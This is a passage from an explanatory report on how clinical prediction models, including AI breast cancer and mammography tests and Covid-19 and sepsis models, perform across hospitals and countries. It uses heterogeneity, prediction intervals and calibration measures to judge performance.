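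Van Leeuwen and colleagues analysed all 469 models together instead of estimating τ one model at a time. They assumed that each model has its own τ and that these values follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of τ). The fitted distribution has a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015. (The body of the preprint prints 0.15 in one place, but the fitted parameters give 0.015.) In this distribution, τ lies between about 0.03 and 0.09 for 95% of models, which makes CRUSADE one of the least stable.

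Even a τ of 0.05 means that the prediction interval extends at least 0.1 either side of the average AUC, however many hospitals have tested the model. A model with an average AUC of 0.73, typical of the registry, could therefore have an AUC from 0.63 to 0.83 in a new clinic.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues next tried empirical Bayes. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values, and updates it with data. Here they estimated the prior from the other models in the registry. The estimate of τ stays close to the registry's for a model with one or two tests, and depends mostly on the model's own results once it has dozens. One version used a prior for τ alone, and another added a prior for the average AUC, with mean 0.73 and standard deviation 0.07.

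They checked the methods against results the methods had not used. They took the first one to five tests of a model, calculated a 95% prediction interval for the next test, widened it to allow for that test's sampling error, and checked whether the observed AUC fell inside. For a sound method, it should fall inside about 95% of the time.

- The common-effect model fell well short, and adding tests didn't cure it.
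- The random-effects model with τ estimated by REML fell far short after a single test, when it has to set τ to zero, and came close to 95% only with five or more.
- Both Bayesian versions were close to 95% throughout.
- So was an ordinary random-effects analysis with τ simply fixed at 0.055.

The fixed value works nearly as well as the full Bayesian model, and anyone can use it with standard software. After one test, the single best guess of the next AUC from the version with both priors was on average about one percentage point closer than the other methods' guesses. That advantage shrank as tests accumulated.

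Applying the registry priors to CRUSADE's first test alone lowers the estimate from 0.82 to about 0.78, because an unusually good first result is probably partly due to luck or a favourable hospital. The prediction interval becomes roughly 0.64 to 0.92, which includes the average of 0.69 later found across nine tests. That average was well below the first report's interval of 0.77 to 0.87.

The REML intervals that did badly in this comparison used a multiplier of 1.96. The larger multiplier from a t-distribution with k−2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of tests, would have widened them, and with three tests would have made them too wide to be useful. That multiplier is undefined for models with one or two tests, which make up most of the registry. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, the 2025 journal version, limits its criticism of the usual methods to models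 with fewer than five tests.

### The breast cancer test with a borrowed τ

The five breast cancer cohorts are compatible with any τ from zero to about 0.12, so they give no reason to reject the registry's 0.055.

| τ | Source | Average C-index | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | the five cohorts (DerSimonian-Laird) | 0.71 | 0.64–0.78 |
| 0.020 | the five cohorts (REML) | 0.71 | 0.62–0.79 |
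| 0.055 | 469 cardiovascular models | 0.69 | 0.57–0.82 |

The first two rows use a multiplier of 3.18. The last row uses 1.96, as van Leeuwen and colleagues did when they fixed τ. The average drops slightly as τ increases because the small cohorts get more weight.

The borrowed value of τ comes from a registry of models for heart disease and stroke, published between 1990 and 2015, that predict whether an event will happen. The breast cancer test instead ranks women by when a recurrence will happen, in data with heavy censoring. The true τ could be smaller, because a C-index for survival data is often closer to 0.5 than the AUC for the same model, which reduces the differences between hospitals. Witowski and colleagues also ran one procedure on every cohort, whereas the registry's tests came from many teams with their own definitions. The true τ could also be larger, because differences in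 staining and scanning can affect a model that reads microscope slides but not a score made from age and blood pressure.

The range 0.57 to 0.82 is what a cautious reader might expect before seeing how AI pathology models vary across dozens of hospitals, and nobody has those data yet. It is not an estimate for breast cancer. The choice of τ still matters a good deal, because 0.64 would be a modest but usable result and 0.57 would be close to guessing.

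### Perfect on average, wrong in most places

Calibration can vary much more than discrimination. Riley and colleagues describe a model by Debray's team that estimates whether a patient with suspected deep vein thrombosis has a clot. The model is diagnostic rather than prognostic, but the statistics are the same. The team tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, of whom 1,897 (19%) had a clot.

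The E/O ratio is the inverse of the O/E ratio, so a value above 1 means that the model predicts too many events. The reported average was 1.02, almost perfect, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32, but the prediction interval was 0.38 to 2.72. For every 100 patients who have a clot, the model might predict 38 clots in one new setting and 272 in another.

An average near 1 means only that the overestimates and underestimates balanced out across the 12 studies. The width of the intervals implies a τ of about 0.42 on the logarithmic scale, so an error of 50% in either direction would not be unusual. Discrimination varied less, with a prediction interval of 0.64 to 0.73 for the C-index, but it was moderate at best. Riley and colleagues judged the model inadequate without changes such as recalibration or additional predictors.

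A prediction interval can also show that a model is likely to have the same fault in a new clinic. The Covid-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, tested in 24 cohorts, had an average calibration slope of 0.50, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66. Because the whole interval is below 1, a new hospital can expect predictions that are too extreme. The O/E ratio, as described earlier, could be above or below 1. A hospital could correct for the extreme predictions in advance but would need its own data to correct the O/E ratio.

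### The chance that it will be good enough

A clinic that has to decide whether to adopt a model may find a range awkward to use. The same calculation can give a probability instead. The random-effects model implies a distribution for the true performance in a new setting, centred on the average and with the spread √(τ² + SE²), and researchers can read off how much of it lies above any minimum they choose. For the breast cancer test:

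| Minimum C-index | Chance in a new setting, τ = 0.012 | Chance in a new setting, τ = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 97% | 76% |
| 0.70 | 66% | 47% |

Even with the smaller τ, a new hospital has about a one in three chance of a true C-index below 0.70, because the published average of 0.71 is so close to that minimum. If a clinic will accept an E/O ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, the thrombosis model has a little over a one in three chance of falling within that range in a new population, even though its average is 1.02.

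Multiplying the chance of adequate discrimination by the chance of adequate calibration doesn't give the chance of both, because a setting with poor discrimination may also tend to have poor calibration. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, account for this link by pooling several measures jointly.

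The conclusion depends on the minimum acceptable performance, which researchers often choose badly. Van Calster and colleagues criticise papers that declare a model validated because its C-index passes 0.7 or 0.8, or because the confidence interval includes the figure from the original paper. They point out that these criteria have no scientific basis. The second is also easier for a small study to meet than a large one, because the small study's confidence interval is wider.

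Net benefit gives a more defensible minimum because, unlike a C-index, it is tied to a clinic's decision about whether to use the model. The paper on Bayesian sample size sets a risk threshold of 20% and requires 90% confidence that whichever strategy looks best in the validation sample, using the model or not, is also best in the target population.

### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling models "externally valid". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a test shows only how a model performed in one place and period. The registry results support this argument.

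The claim is strong against the usual practice of testing a model once, getting a decent C-index and calling the model validated, because CRUSADE's first test met that standard. It is weaker against a model with good results in tens of varied locations and little variation between them. Van Calster and colleagues call such results reassuring, but add that there would still be no "100% guarantee" for a new location. If validity requires a guarantee, then no model is valid, but neither is any drug or laboratory test, and the claim no longer helps separate good evidence from bad.

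Whether a model will do well enough in the next clinic depends on its average AUC and the AUC the clinic needs, as well as on the registry's τ. With a τ of 0.05, a model with an average AUC of 0.68 would miss a target of 0.70 in most clinics, while a model with an average of 0.90 would stay above 0.80 nearly everywhere. QRISK2 is closer to the second case. Its prediction interval is 0.76 to 0.88, so a British practice that needs a C-index of 0.75 can be fairly sure of getting it. Riley and colleagues also show how to find the exceptions, by plotting each practice's C-index against its precision and marking the range in which 95% of results should fall. About 18 of the 364 practices would lie outside that range by chance, and the ones far below it deserve a closer look. These results cover only how well QRISK2 ranks patients, and only in one country's general practices.

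Another reply is that a model was never meant to work everywhere. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) argues that a model should work for the population and outcome it was developed for, and should be tested on new, representative data from that population. On this view, a poor result in a very different country is not a failure, because nobody should have used the model there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) also ties validation to a target population. It uses a generative model, an AI model that learns what a set of patients looks like, to measure similarity patient by patient. Its test case is death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure in 23,418 patients from 16 Dutch centres.

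This reply is right that calling a model "validated" requires saying who the patients are, but it is less convincing as an answer to variation in performance. The 364 practices all belong to the population QRISK2 was built for, and its C-index still varies between them by more than chance would explain. Calling all 12 thrombosis studies one target population would not have made that model's predictions less erratic.

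*All models are local* (2023) goes furthest, proposing to replace external validation with repeated validation at each site that uses the model. Van Calster and colleagues recommend local testing and monitoring in addition to tests elsewhere. Their position is more practical because local tests need many patients. In the earlier Covid-19 example, estimating the calibration slope precisely required 408 events. A clinic that sees a few dozen breast cancer recurrences a year would need about a decade to reach that number. Until then, its best evidence is how widely the model's performance has varied in other hospitals.

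## How have AI cancer tests done in outside cohorts from several countries?

The prediction interval of 0.64 to 0.78 for the breast cancer recurrence test is based on only five C-indices. How much a hospital in Poland or Brazil can rely on the test depends on where the patients came from, how the developers built the model, and whether an existing test would have done as well.

### From a slide to a score

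The main input is a thin slice of tumour on glass, stained pink and purple, which pathologists already make for nearly every patient. A scanner turns the slide into a very large image, and software cuts the image into small tiles. A network called Kestrel converts each tile into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. A second model combines these numbers with the patient's clinical data to produce the score from 0 to 1.

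In *Squeezing Performance from Pathology Foundation Models with Chained Hyperparameter Searches*, Cappadona, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Kestrel on about 400 million tiles from 45,000 slides covering many types of cancer. They used DINOv2, a method in which a network learns to give matching descriptions to different crops of the same image. Their contribution was to tune the training settings in three rounds, each time using more data or a larger network and searching a narrower range of settings. Kestrel matched or beat published slide models, although its dataset was relatively small.

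Only the second model learned from outcomes. Witowski and colleagues trained it on 4,659 patients in ten cohorts and evaluated it on 3,502 patients in five other cohorts. Of those 3,502 women, 279 had a recurrence.

Cappadona and colleagues' abstract doesn't name the source of their slides, and it is unclear whether Kestrel was trained on slides from TCGA, which supplied one of the test cohorts. If it was, the network had an advantage on those patients. However, excluding TCGA lowers the average C-index only from 0.71 to about 0.70.

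### Seven countries in the data, two in the test

The 8,161 patients in Witowski and colleagues' study came from seven countries, but the test patients came from only two. Four of the five test cohorts were American, and they included 3,233 of the 3,502 test patients (92%). These cohorts came from the Providence health system in the western United States, TCGA, the University of Chicago, and the Karmanos cancer centre in Detroit. The fifth cohort, from the university hospital in Basel, included the other 269 patients.

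Recurrences were even scarcer outside the United States. Basel, Chicago and Karmanos had 67 between them, so Basel alone fell well short of the 100 events in the old rule of thumb. Training on patients from several countries may well have helped the model work in unfamiliar hospitals, but we can't tell from this evaluation, because the only other country in the test was Switzerland, which is rich and has a well-equipped health system.

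### The contest with the gene test

Doctors use Oncotype DX, which measures the activity of 21 genes, to decide whether a woman with hormone-sensitive breast cancer needs chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment. All 858 patients in the Basel, Chicago and Karmanos cohorts had an Oncotype DX result, so Witowski and colleagues could compare it with the AI test in the same women. The average C-index was 0.67 (0.61 to 0.74) for the AI test and 0.61 (0.49 to 0.73) for Oncotype DX.

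The AI test's hazard ratios were similar in all three cohorts, while the gene test's was twice as high in Chicago as at Karmanos. In Chicago, which had almost half the patients, the gene test had a higher C-index than the AI test. Its average C-index across the three cohorts was only 0.61, so it must have averaged below 0.6 in the other two.

The gene test's interval is nearly twice as wide as the AI test's, even though the patients are the same. If the two tests had similar standard errors within each cohort, the gene test's true C-index would have to vary between cohorts with a standard deviation (τ) of about 0.09 to produce an interval that wide. This also suggests that the AI test is steadier across cohorts, but three cohorts with 67 recurrences are too few to establish it.

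The evidence that the AI test is better on average is also weak. The two averages differ by 0.06, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.07 if the averages were independent. Both tests were run on the same women, so the real standard error is probably smaller. A proper comparison would calculate the difference within each cohort and pool the differences.

In the 2024 preprint, Witowski and colleagues called the AI test "more accurate" than Oncotype DX. In the abstract of the 2026 journal article, they claim only "numerically higher discrimination", a phrase medical authors typically use when a difference could be due to chance. Providence, the health system that supplied the largest test cohort, lists the same two C-indices under the heading "Superior Accuracy" in its publicity piece, *Research Shows AI Could Help More Breast Cancer Patients*.

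A more basic problem is that doctors had already used the gene test to choose treatment. Suppose that without chemotherapy, cancer would return in 30% of women with a high gene score and 10% of women with a low one. If the high scorers have chemotherapy and it cuts their risk by a third, cancer returns in 20% of them. The gap narrows from threefold to twofold, and the gene test's C-index falls, because the test led to effective treatment. The AI score played no part in choosing the treatment, so this effect lowers its C-index less.

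In the Basel data, the AI test placed 44% of the women with high gene scores in its low-risk group. If some of those women avoided a recurrence because their gene scores led to chemotherapy, the comparison would favour the AI test, since its low-risk predictions would look correct partly because of that treatment. A fair comparison needs women who all had the same treatment whatever their gene score, which usually means a randomised trial.

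When Witowski and colleagues fitted a single model containing both scores, the AI score kept a hazard ratio of 3.11 (1.91 to 5.09), so it carries information that the gene score lacks. This is better evidence for the AI test than the gap between the C-indices, because it doesn't require one test to outperform the other. It suggests that doctors might use the two together. Treatment could still have distorted this result.

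Guidelines recommend no prognostic test for triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that most targeted drugs act on. In these patients, the AI test had a C-index of 0.71 (0.62 to 0.81) and a hazard ratio of 3.81 (2.35 to 6.17), with a p-value of 0.02. A hazard ratio with an interval that far from 1 would normally have a p-value below 0.001. The Hartung-Knapp method gives 0.02 when there are only two cohorts, so the result probably comes from two. If so, the finding is promising but early, and Providence goes too far in calling the test reliable for this group.

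Jan Witowski and Krzysztof Geras, the first and last authors, founded Ataraxis AI, the company that sells the test, so they have a financial stake in its results. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but unconnected researchers have done few evaluations of the breast cancer test so far. In the cardiology registry, new models did better in evaluations published in the same article as the model than in later evaluations by unconnected researchers.

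### Turning the score into a risk

The team has since converted the score, which was not a probability, into a predicted probability of recurrence. They fitted a smooth curve to do this using 5,351 patients in 13 cohorts, then checked the predictions in 3,457 patients from five separate cohorts, apparently almost the same patients as in the main evaluation. They sorted these patients into four groups by predicted risk and compared each group's median prediction with its observed recurrence rate.

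To measure agreement they used Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) ÷ (var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Here x is the predicted risk, y is the observed rate, and cov(x, y) is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The CCC reaches 1 only when the points lie on the diagonal, where predicted risk equals observed rate, while an ordinary correlation reaches 1 when they lie on any rising straight line. The invented model B, which doubled everyone's risk, has a correlation of 1 but a CCC of 0.58.

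| Version of the AI score | CCC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 (−0.14 to 0.63) |
| Converted to a risk | 0.92 (0.53 to 0.99) |
| Converted, women with an Oncotype DX result only | 0.90 (0.19 to 0.99) |

The square of the ordinary correlation was 0.98 for both the original and the converted score, so using it to judge calibration would have revealed no problem with the original. A separate analysis of the Basel patients cited a similar statistic, an R² of 0.85, as evidence that predictions closely matched ten-year recurrence rates, but R² can't establish that.

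The team was right to fit the conversion curve on some cohorts and then check it on others. But the coefficient is based on only four points, which is why its interval is so wide. Each point also combines patients from several hospitals, so errors at different hospitals could cancel out.

The team also reported poor calibration for Oncotype DX, with CCCs from 0.13 to 0.47. They took the test's risk estimates from five-year results of SWOG 8814, a trial that enrolled postmenopausal women with cancer in their lymph nodes around 1990. Treatment has improved since then, so these estimates should differ from the risks of recent patients, and the low CCCs may reflect the trial's age more than any fault in the gene test.

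### New patients and new uses

*Prognostic performance of an AI-based recurrence risk model*, a preprint from June 2026, is the most informative follow-up. It covers 892 women from Dordrecht, in the Netherlands, whose cancers looked low-risk by the usual clinical criteria. The C-index was 0.71, the same as the average in the main evaluation. That is encouraging because low-risk women resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. The study also adds a third country to the test.

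Among the 299 women who had no drug treatment after surgery, the C-index was 0.78 and the five-year AUC was 0.81. This group gives the cleaner measure of the test's ability because drugs did not alter their outcomes. But such a small, low-risk group must have had few recurrences, so the 0.78 is imprecise.

The researchers also compared treated and untreated women whom the AI test placed in its low-risk group. In both groups, 96% were alive without recurrence at five years and 86% at ten. The researchers suggest that such women may have a good prognosis with or without treatment. But doctors chose whom to treat, and presumably chose the women they thought were at higher risk, so treatment could have helped those women and still left the two groups with the same results. Most of the recurrences and deaths came after year five, later than many studies follow their patients.

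The analysis of the 269 Basel patients adds less, because they are the same women who formed the Basel cohort in the main evaluation. It focused on the 167 whose intermediate gene scores gave doctors little guidance. The AI test put 77% of them in its low-risk group and 23% in its high-risk group. Because the test has only two categories, it would reclassify every intermediate patient even if it had no prognostic value, so the reclassification is useful only if the two new groups had different outcomes. Across the whole cohort, the high-risk group had a hazard ratio of 2.37 compared with the low-risk group.

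Other follow-ups concern particular treatment decisions. One focuses on premenopausal women with cancer in one to three lymph nodes, for whom a low gene score doesn't rule out a benefit from chemotherapy. The estimated five-year recurrence rate was 9.1% in the quarter of patients with the lowest AI scores and 25.7% in the quarter with the highest. In *Evaluating an AI-Based Prognostic Test to Guide Adjuvant CDK4/6 Inhibitor Selection* (2026), researchers asked whether adding pathology data would improve on the clinical criteria doctors use to choose patients for ribociclib, a drug that slows cancer cell division.

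These studies mix questions of prognosis and treatment benefit. Unlike a prognostic test, a predictive test estimates how much a treatment would change a patient's outcome. Ataraxis AI sells RISK to estimate the chance of recurrence and CTX to estimate the benefit of chemotherapy. The Dordrecht preprint uses the name CTX, but its C-indices measure prognosis. A woman can have a high risk of recurrence that chemotherapy would not reduce. Showing that a test identifies who benefits generally requires patients randomly assigned to treatment.

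### A model that learned to imitate the gene test

A model published in 2026 used data from TAILORx, a large trial that randomly assigned women with mid-range Oncotype DX scores to hormone treatment alone or with chemotherapy. The model works from routine slides, and its builders tested it on 5,497 patients in six outside cohorts from Israel, the United States, Australia and elsewhere. This test covered a wider geographical range than the one in the Witowski study.

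The AUCs in those cohorts ranged from 0.858 to 0.903. They can't be ranked against the 0.71 because they measure how well the model identifies women whose Oncotype DX score is 26 or more, the level at which doctors usually recommend chemotherapy. A model that copied the gene test perfectly would have an AUC of 1 but would predict recurrence only as well as the gene test does. In the three cohorts where Witowski and colleagues measured how well the gene test predicts recurrence, its C-index was 0.61.

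When a model is tested against a gene score, every patient with a score can be included immediately, without years of follow-up or censoring. High scores are also much more common than recurrences, so the AUCs are fairly precise. If the six cohorts were equal in size and 15% of the women in each had a high score, the standard error of each AUC would be about 0.019, and chance alone would spread the six results over a range of about 0.05. The observed range is 0.045, so the results are compatible with a model that predicts the gene score equally well everywhere. Such a model would be valuable in countries where few patients can afford the gene test.

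In TAILORx, chemotherapy clearly benefited premenopausal women whom the model classified as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.63, 0.46 to 0.86). Among postmenopausal women classified as low-risk, the hazard ratio was 0.94 (0.78 to 1.12), which is compatible with no benefit. But the two groups differ in menopausal status as well as AI risk, and the original analysis of TAILORx had already found that chemotherapy helped mainly women aged 50 or younger. To isolate what the model adds, researchers have to compare high-risk and low-risk women of the same menopausal status.

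The model's developers also highlight 151 postmenopausal women, 31.3% of those with high clinical risk, whom the model moved to low risk and who had no benefit from chemotherapy. This group is too small to support a firm conclusion. If 15 of the women had a recurrence, split about evenly between the two treatments, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio would run from just over a third of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate, so chemotherapy could halve the risk in such a group without the data showing it.

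### Hazard ratios from 3.93 to 9

RlapsRisk BC, from the French company Owkin, also combines slides with clinical data. It is for women whose cancer has oestrogen receptors but not HER2, a growth-promoting protein. *Clinical Validation of RlapsRisk BC in an international multi-cohorts setting* (2025) reports that the model separated low-risk from high-risk patients in every validation cohort, with hazard ratios from 3.93 to about 9.

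That looks much stronger than the Ataraxis test's hazard ratio of 2.37 in Basel, but hazard ratios between two groups depend on where each team set its cutoff and how varied its patients were.

The range from 3.93 to 9 is also hard to interpret without the standard errors. The standard error of the log hazard ratio between two groups is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in each group. If a cohort had 30 events in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group, the standard error would be about 0.37. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 1.9 to 8.0 for a hazard ratio of 3.93, and about 4.4 to 18 for a hazard ratio of 9. Two cohorts of that size could easily give these results even if the true hazard ratio were the same in both, but the same results from cohorts ten times larger would show that the test works much better in some places than in others.

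A hazard ratio also doesn't show whether a model improves on what doctors already do. *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification* (Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared Stratipath Breast, another slide-based test, with ordinary grading, which a pathologist does by eye. The study used 2,466 postmenopausal women who had not had chemotherapy, so that treatment could not hide a high risk. Women in the highest of the test's five risk groups had 3.25 times the rate of distant recurrence of those in the lowest. The test's C-index was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for ordinary grading.

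The Witowski evaluation also reported 0.71, but the match is a coincidence because the patients and endpoints differ. Still, the Danish result shows why a C-index should be compared with that of another method on the same patients. On this main measure, Stratipath only equalled a method that hospitals already have, though it may have other merits. Pathologists often disagree about grades, and about half of patients fall into the middle grade, where the AI groups still had some prognostic value (p = 0.05).

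### Mirai, an earlier test in five countries

Mirai is older than these tests and, unlike them, estimates the chance that a woman having a screening mammogram will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes it as processing all four standard X-ray views together, while its predecessor processed each view separately.

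In 2022, Adam Yala and colleagues, who built Mirai, reported testing it on 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 women at seven hospitals. Of these mammograms, 3,815 were followed by cancer within five years, far more events than in the Witowski study.

| Hospital | Country | C-index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | United States | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) |
| Novant | United States | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) |
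| Emory | United States | 0.77 (0.75–0.79) |
| Maccabi-Assuta | Israel | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| Karolinska | Sweden | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) |
| Chang Gung | Taiwan | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) |
| Barretos | Brazil | 0.84 (0.81–0.88) |

Few AI cancer models have been tested better on outside cohorts than Mirai. It was trained on mammograms from Massachusetts General, so only the other six cohorts are outside tests. It did no worse abroad than in the United States. Pooling the six with the DerSimonian-Laird method gives an average C-index of 0.79 and a τ of 0.025, with a prediction interval of 0.71 to 0.87.

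Mirai scored below that interval in a later test. In 2023, Vignesh Arasu and colleagues compared five AI models, including Mirai, in women screened by Kaiser Permanente in northern California. The models' five-year AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age and family history. One likely reason for the lower scores is that the study included only women whose mammogram showed no visible cancer. When a test set includes visible tumours, the AUC reflects how well a model detects them as well as how well it predicts future ones. Mirai's scores may therefore depend as much on which women researchers include as on the country they live in.

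Mirai's results show a limit of prediction intervals. The six hospitals differed in country, equipment and population, but the same team ran all the tests to one design. The interval applies to a new hospital tested in the same way, so it does not cover the Californian study, which tested Mirai differently.

Good results on outside cohorts don't show whether using Mirai helps patients. Researchers are studying this with trials that offer women at high predicted risk an MRI scan. The paper on data reuse simulates a simplified version, assuming a cancer incidence of 2% and a 30% reduction with MRI. A conventional trial would need about 7,300 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a new version of Mirai might come out before it finished. The paper therefore proposes reusing data from patients for whom the old and new models agree, and checks how often they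 agree on 130,712 mammograms from San Francisco.

### Who reports calibration and spread

The four multi-cohort evaluations differ in what they measured and in how much a reader can learn about the next hospital.

| Model | Outside test | Outcome | Headline result | Information on spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witowski and colleagues | 5 cohorts, United States and Switzerland | recurrence | average C-index 0.71 | result and interval for each cohort |
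| TAILORx-trained model | 6 cohorts, including Israel, United States and Australia | gene score of 26 or more | AUC 0.858–0.903 | range |
| RlapsRisk BC | several international cohorts | recurrence | hazard ratio 3.93 to about 9 | range |
| Mirai | 6 hospitals in 5 countries, plus its own | cancer diagnosis within five years | C-index 0.75–0.84 | result and interval for each hospital |

None of the four teams gives a prediction interval among its headline results. The Witowski and Mirai results include an interval for each cohort, so readers can calculate a prediction interval from them, as above. They couldn't do so from the range of results alone, because a range mixes true differences between cohorts with chance and tends to widen as researchers add cohorts.

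Calibration gets less attention than discrimination for all four tests. The Ataraxis team has checked the calibration of its recurrence test, but only on pooled data from all the hospitals. The main results reported for the TAILORx model (AUCs) and RlapsRisk BC (hazard ratios) don't measure calibration.

One team working with simpler data measured both discrimination and calibration in outside cohorts. It adapted PREDICT, a British tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery from facts such as tumour size and grade, by re-estimating its weights on patients from MA.27, a trial of hormone drugs. It then tested the result on patients from a multinational trial and on an American cancer registry. The team measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

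## How have models built on hospital records done across countries?

Models that use hospital records are easier to test abroad than models that use microscope slides, because almost every hospital already records its patients' ages, blood pressures and laboratory results. Some have therefore been tested in far more places than any AI cancer test. The models usually rank patients by risk somewhat less accurately in a new country. Their predicted risks can be much further off, and machine learning researchers often don't check them.

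### Eight Covid-19 models in 18 countries

*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022), which Van Calster and colleagues cite, tested eight published models on the records of nearly 47,000 patients admitted to hospital in 18 countries between November 2019 and April 2021. More than a third died. The team divided the patients into 27 cohorts, some single hospitals and others whole countries. They ran the models on every cohort that had the necessary data, then pooled the results using REML and the Hartung-Knapp method.

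None of the eight is a deep-learning model. Six are logistic regression equations, and the other two are point scores made by rounding regression weights. The Wang clinical model needs only three facts: the patient's age and whether he or she has a history of high blood pressure or of heart disease. Four models had an average C-index above 0.70:

| Model | Built in | Cohorts | C-index in the original paper | Average C-index (prediction interval) | Average O/E ratio (prediction interval) | Calibration slope |
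|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | United Kingdom | 6 | 0.79 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | 0.71 (0.21–2.39) | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical | China | 24 | 0.88 | 0.77 (0.63–0.87) | 0.65 (0.23–1.89) | 0.50 |
| Xie | China | 9 | 0.89 | 0.75 (0.58–0.86) | 0.96 (0.21–4.28) | 0.45 |
| Hu | China | 16 | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.41–0.92) | 0.61 (0.15–2.48) | 0.32 |

Ranking these four models by their original C-indices gives the exact reverse of their ranking by average C-index in the new cohorts. A hospital choosing by the original figures would have picked Hu's model, which had the lowest average in the new cohorts, over the 4C score, which had the highest. The three Chinese models also have slopes of 0.50 or less, which de Jong and colleagues think may be due to overfitting.

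A weakness of the 4C score is that it requires measurements, such as a coma score and blood urea level, that many cohorts lacked. Only six had enough of them to test it, while 24 had the three facts the Wang model requires. The four averages therefore come from different sets of patients, and no cohort had the data for all eight models. To compare the models more fairly, the team fitted a regression that accounted for country as well as model. The 4C score still had the highest C-index.

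### What an O/E ratio of 0.65 meant for patients

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients with Covid-19 and the Wang model predicts that 200 of them will die. With an O/E ratio of 0.65, 130 would die. A doctor who reserved intensive care beds for patients with a predicted risk above 30% would give some of those beds to people whose real risk was much lower.

Because the slope is only 0.50, the overestimate is largest for patients with the highest predictions, while the lowest predictions may be too low.

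At the two ends of the prediction interval, 46 or 378 patients would die instead of 130. Underestimating deaths is the more dangerous error, since doctors might withhold care from patients who needed it.

Some of the average error may come from the test itself. The Wang model's developers never published its intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk, so de Jong and colleagues had to approximate it from a printed chart. A mistake in the approximation would push the ratio in the same direction in every cohort, so it could explain part of the 0.65 but not the wide spread between cohorts.

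The Xie model looks far better calibrated on average, with a mean O/E ratio of 0.96, but it is about as likely to be poorly calibrated at a new hospital as the other two models. By the method described earlier for the thrombosis model, the chance that the O/E ratio in a new cohort falls between 0.8 and 1.25 is about 27% for the Xie model, 24% for the Wang model and 29% for the 4C score. The Xie model's overpredictions and underpredictions cancel out more across its nine cohorts, but its errors in individual cohorts are at least as large as those of the other models.

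The regression by country gave a similar result. For every model except one, the estimated O/E ratio was above 1 in some countries and below 1 in others. The exception, a second Wang model that uses laboratory values, had data from only three cohorts. De Jong and colleagues conclude that all eight models need local adjustment before doctors use them. Their data end in April 2021 and mostly predate vaccination, so the models would probably overestimate deaths by more today.

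### Sepsis warnings in three countries

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It is a natural target for AI because intensive care units record vital signs hour by hour, and each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death. *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) was an early multi-country test of deep learning for predicting sepsis. It used 156,309 intensive care stays from five databases, one Swiss, one Dutch and three American. The 2023 journal version kept four of the databases and 136,478 stays.

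The model received 59 vital signs and laboratory values every hour and estimated whether sepsis would begin within six hours. Moor and colleagues left out antibiotics and other treatments because a model could use them as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. They trained a separate version on each database and tested it on held-out patients from the same database and on patients from the others.

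| | Same database | Other databases |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 39% | 29% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

The last two rows are for an alarm threshold that catches 80% of patients with sepsis. At that threshold, false alarms for each correct one rose from about 1.5 to 2.4, and the warning time fell by half. A reader who saw only the AUC would probably underestimate how much less useful the alarm had become.

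The results for other databases also came from a favourable method. For each test database, the team ran every version trained on another database and used the highest of their scores at each hour. This did as well as or better than the best single version, so a hospital that installed a single version could expect an AUC of 0.76 at most.

Part of the loss in performance may reflect a difference in how sepsis was identified. The definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, which the team normally identified from antibiotics plus a laboratory culture. Where a database had no culture records, they used repeated antibiotics instead. In one American database where they could apply both rules, only 69% of the suspected infections that met at least one rule met both.

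Performance fell more in a more recent test. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a database from one hospital in Boston, and then run unchanged on 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin.

The researchers also counted alarms, again setting the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases and silencing the alarm for four hours each time it went off. On a ward with ten patients who don't have sepsis, the model would give about 14 false alarms a day in Boston and 34 in Berlin. In Berlin, patients with sepsis set off 0.18 alarms an hour and patients without it set off 0.14, so an alarm was little help to a nurse in telling who had sepsis.

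The Berlin AUC of 0.67 is closer to Moor's 0.76 than it looks, because the two teams scored their models differently. The Berlin team treated every hour of a stay as a separate prediction. Moor and colleagues allowed one alarm per stay, at the first hour when the score passed the threshold, which in effect uses each patient's highest score. When the Berlin team used the highest score and compared patients over similar lengths of stay, the AUC rose to about 0.75. A third method, with one prediction six hours before sepsis began, gave 0.61. The model and the patients were the same each time, so differences between published AUCs from different countries may partly reflect how the models were scored.

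### Intensive care models and the same two databases

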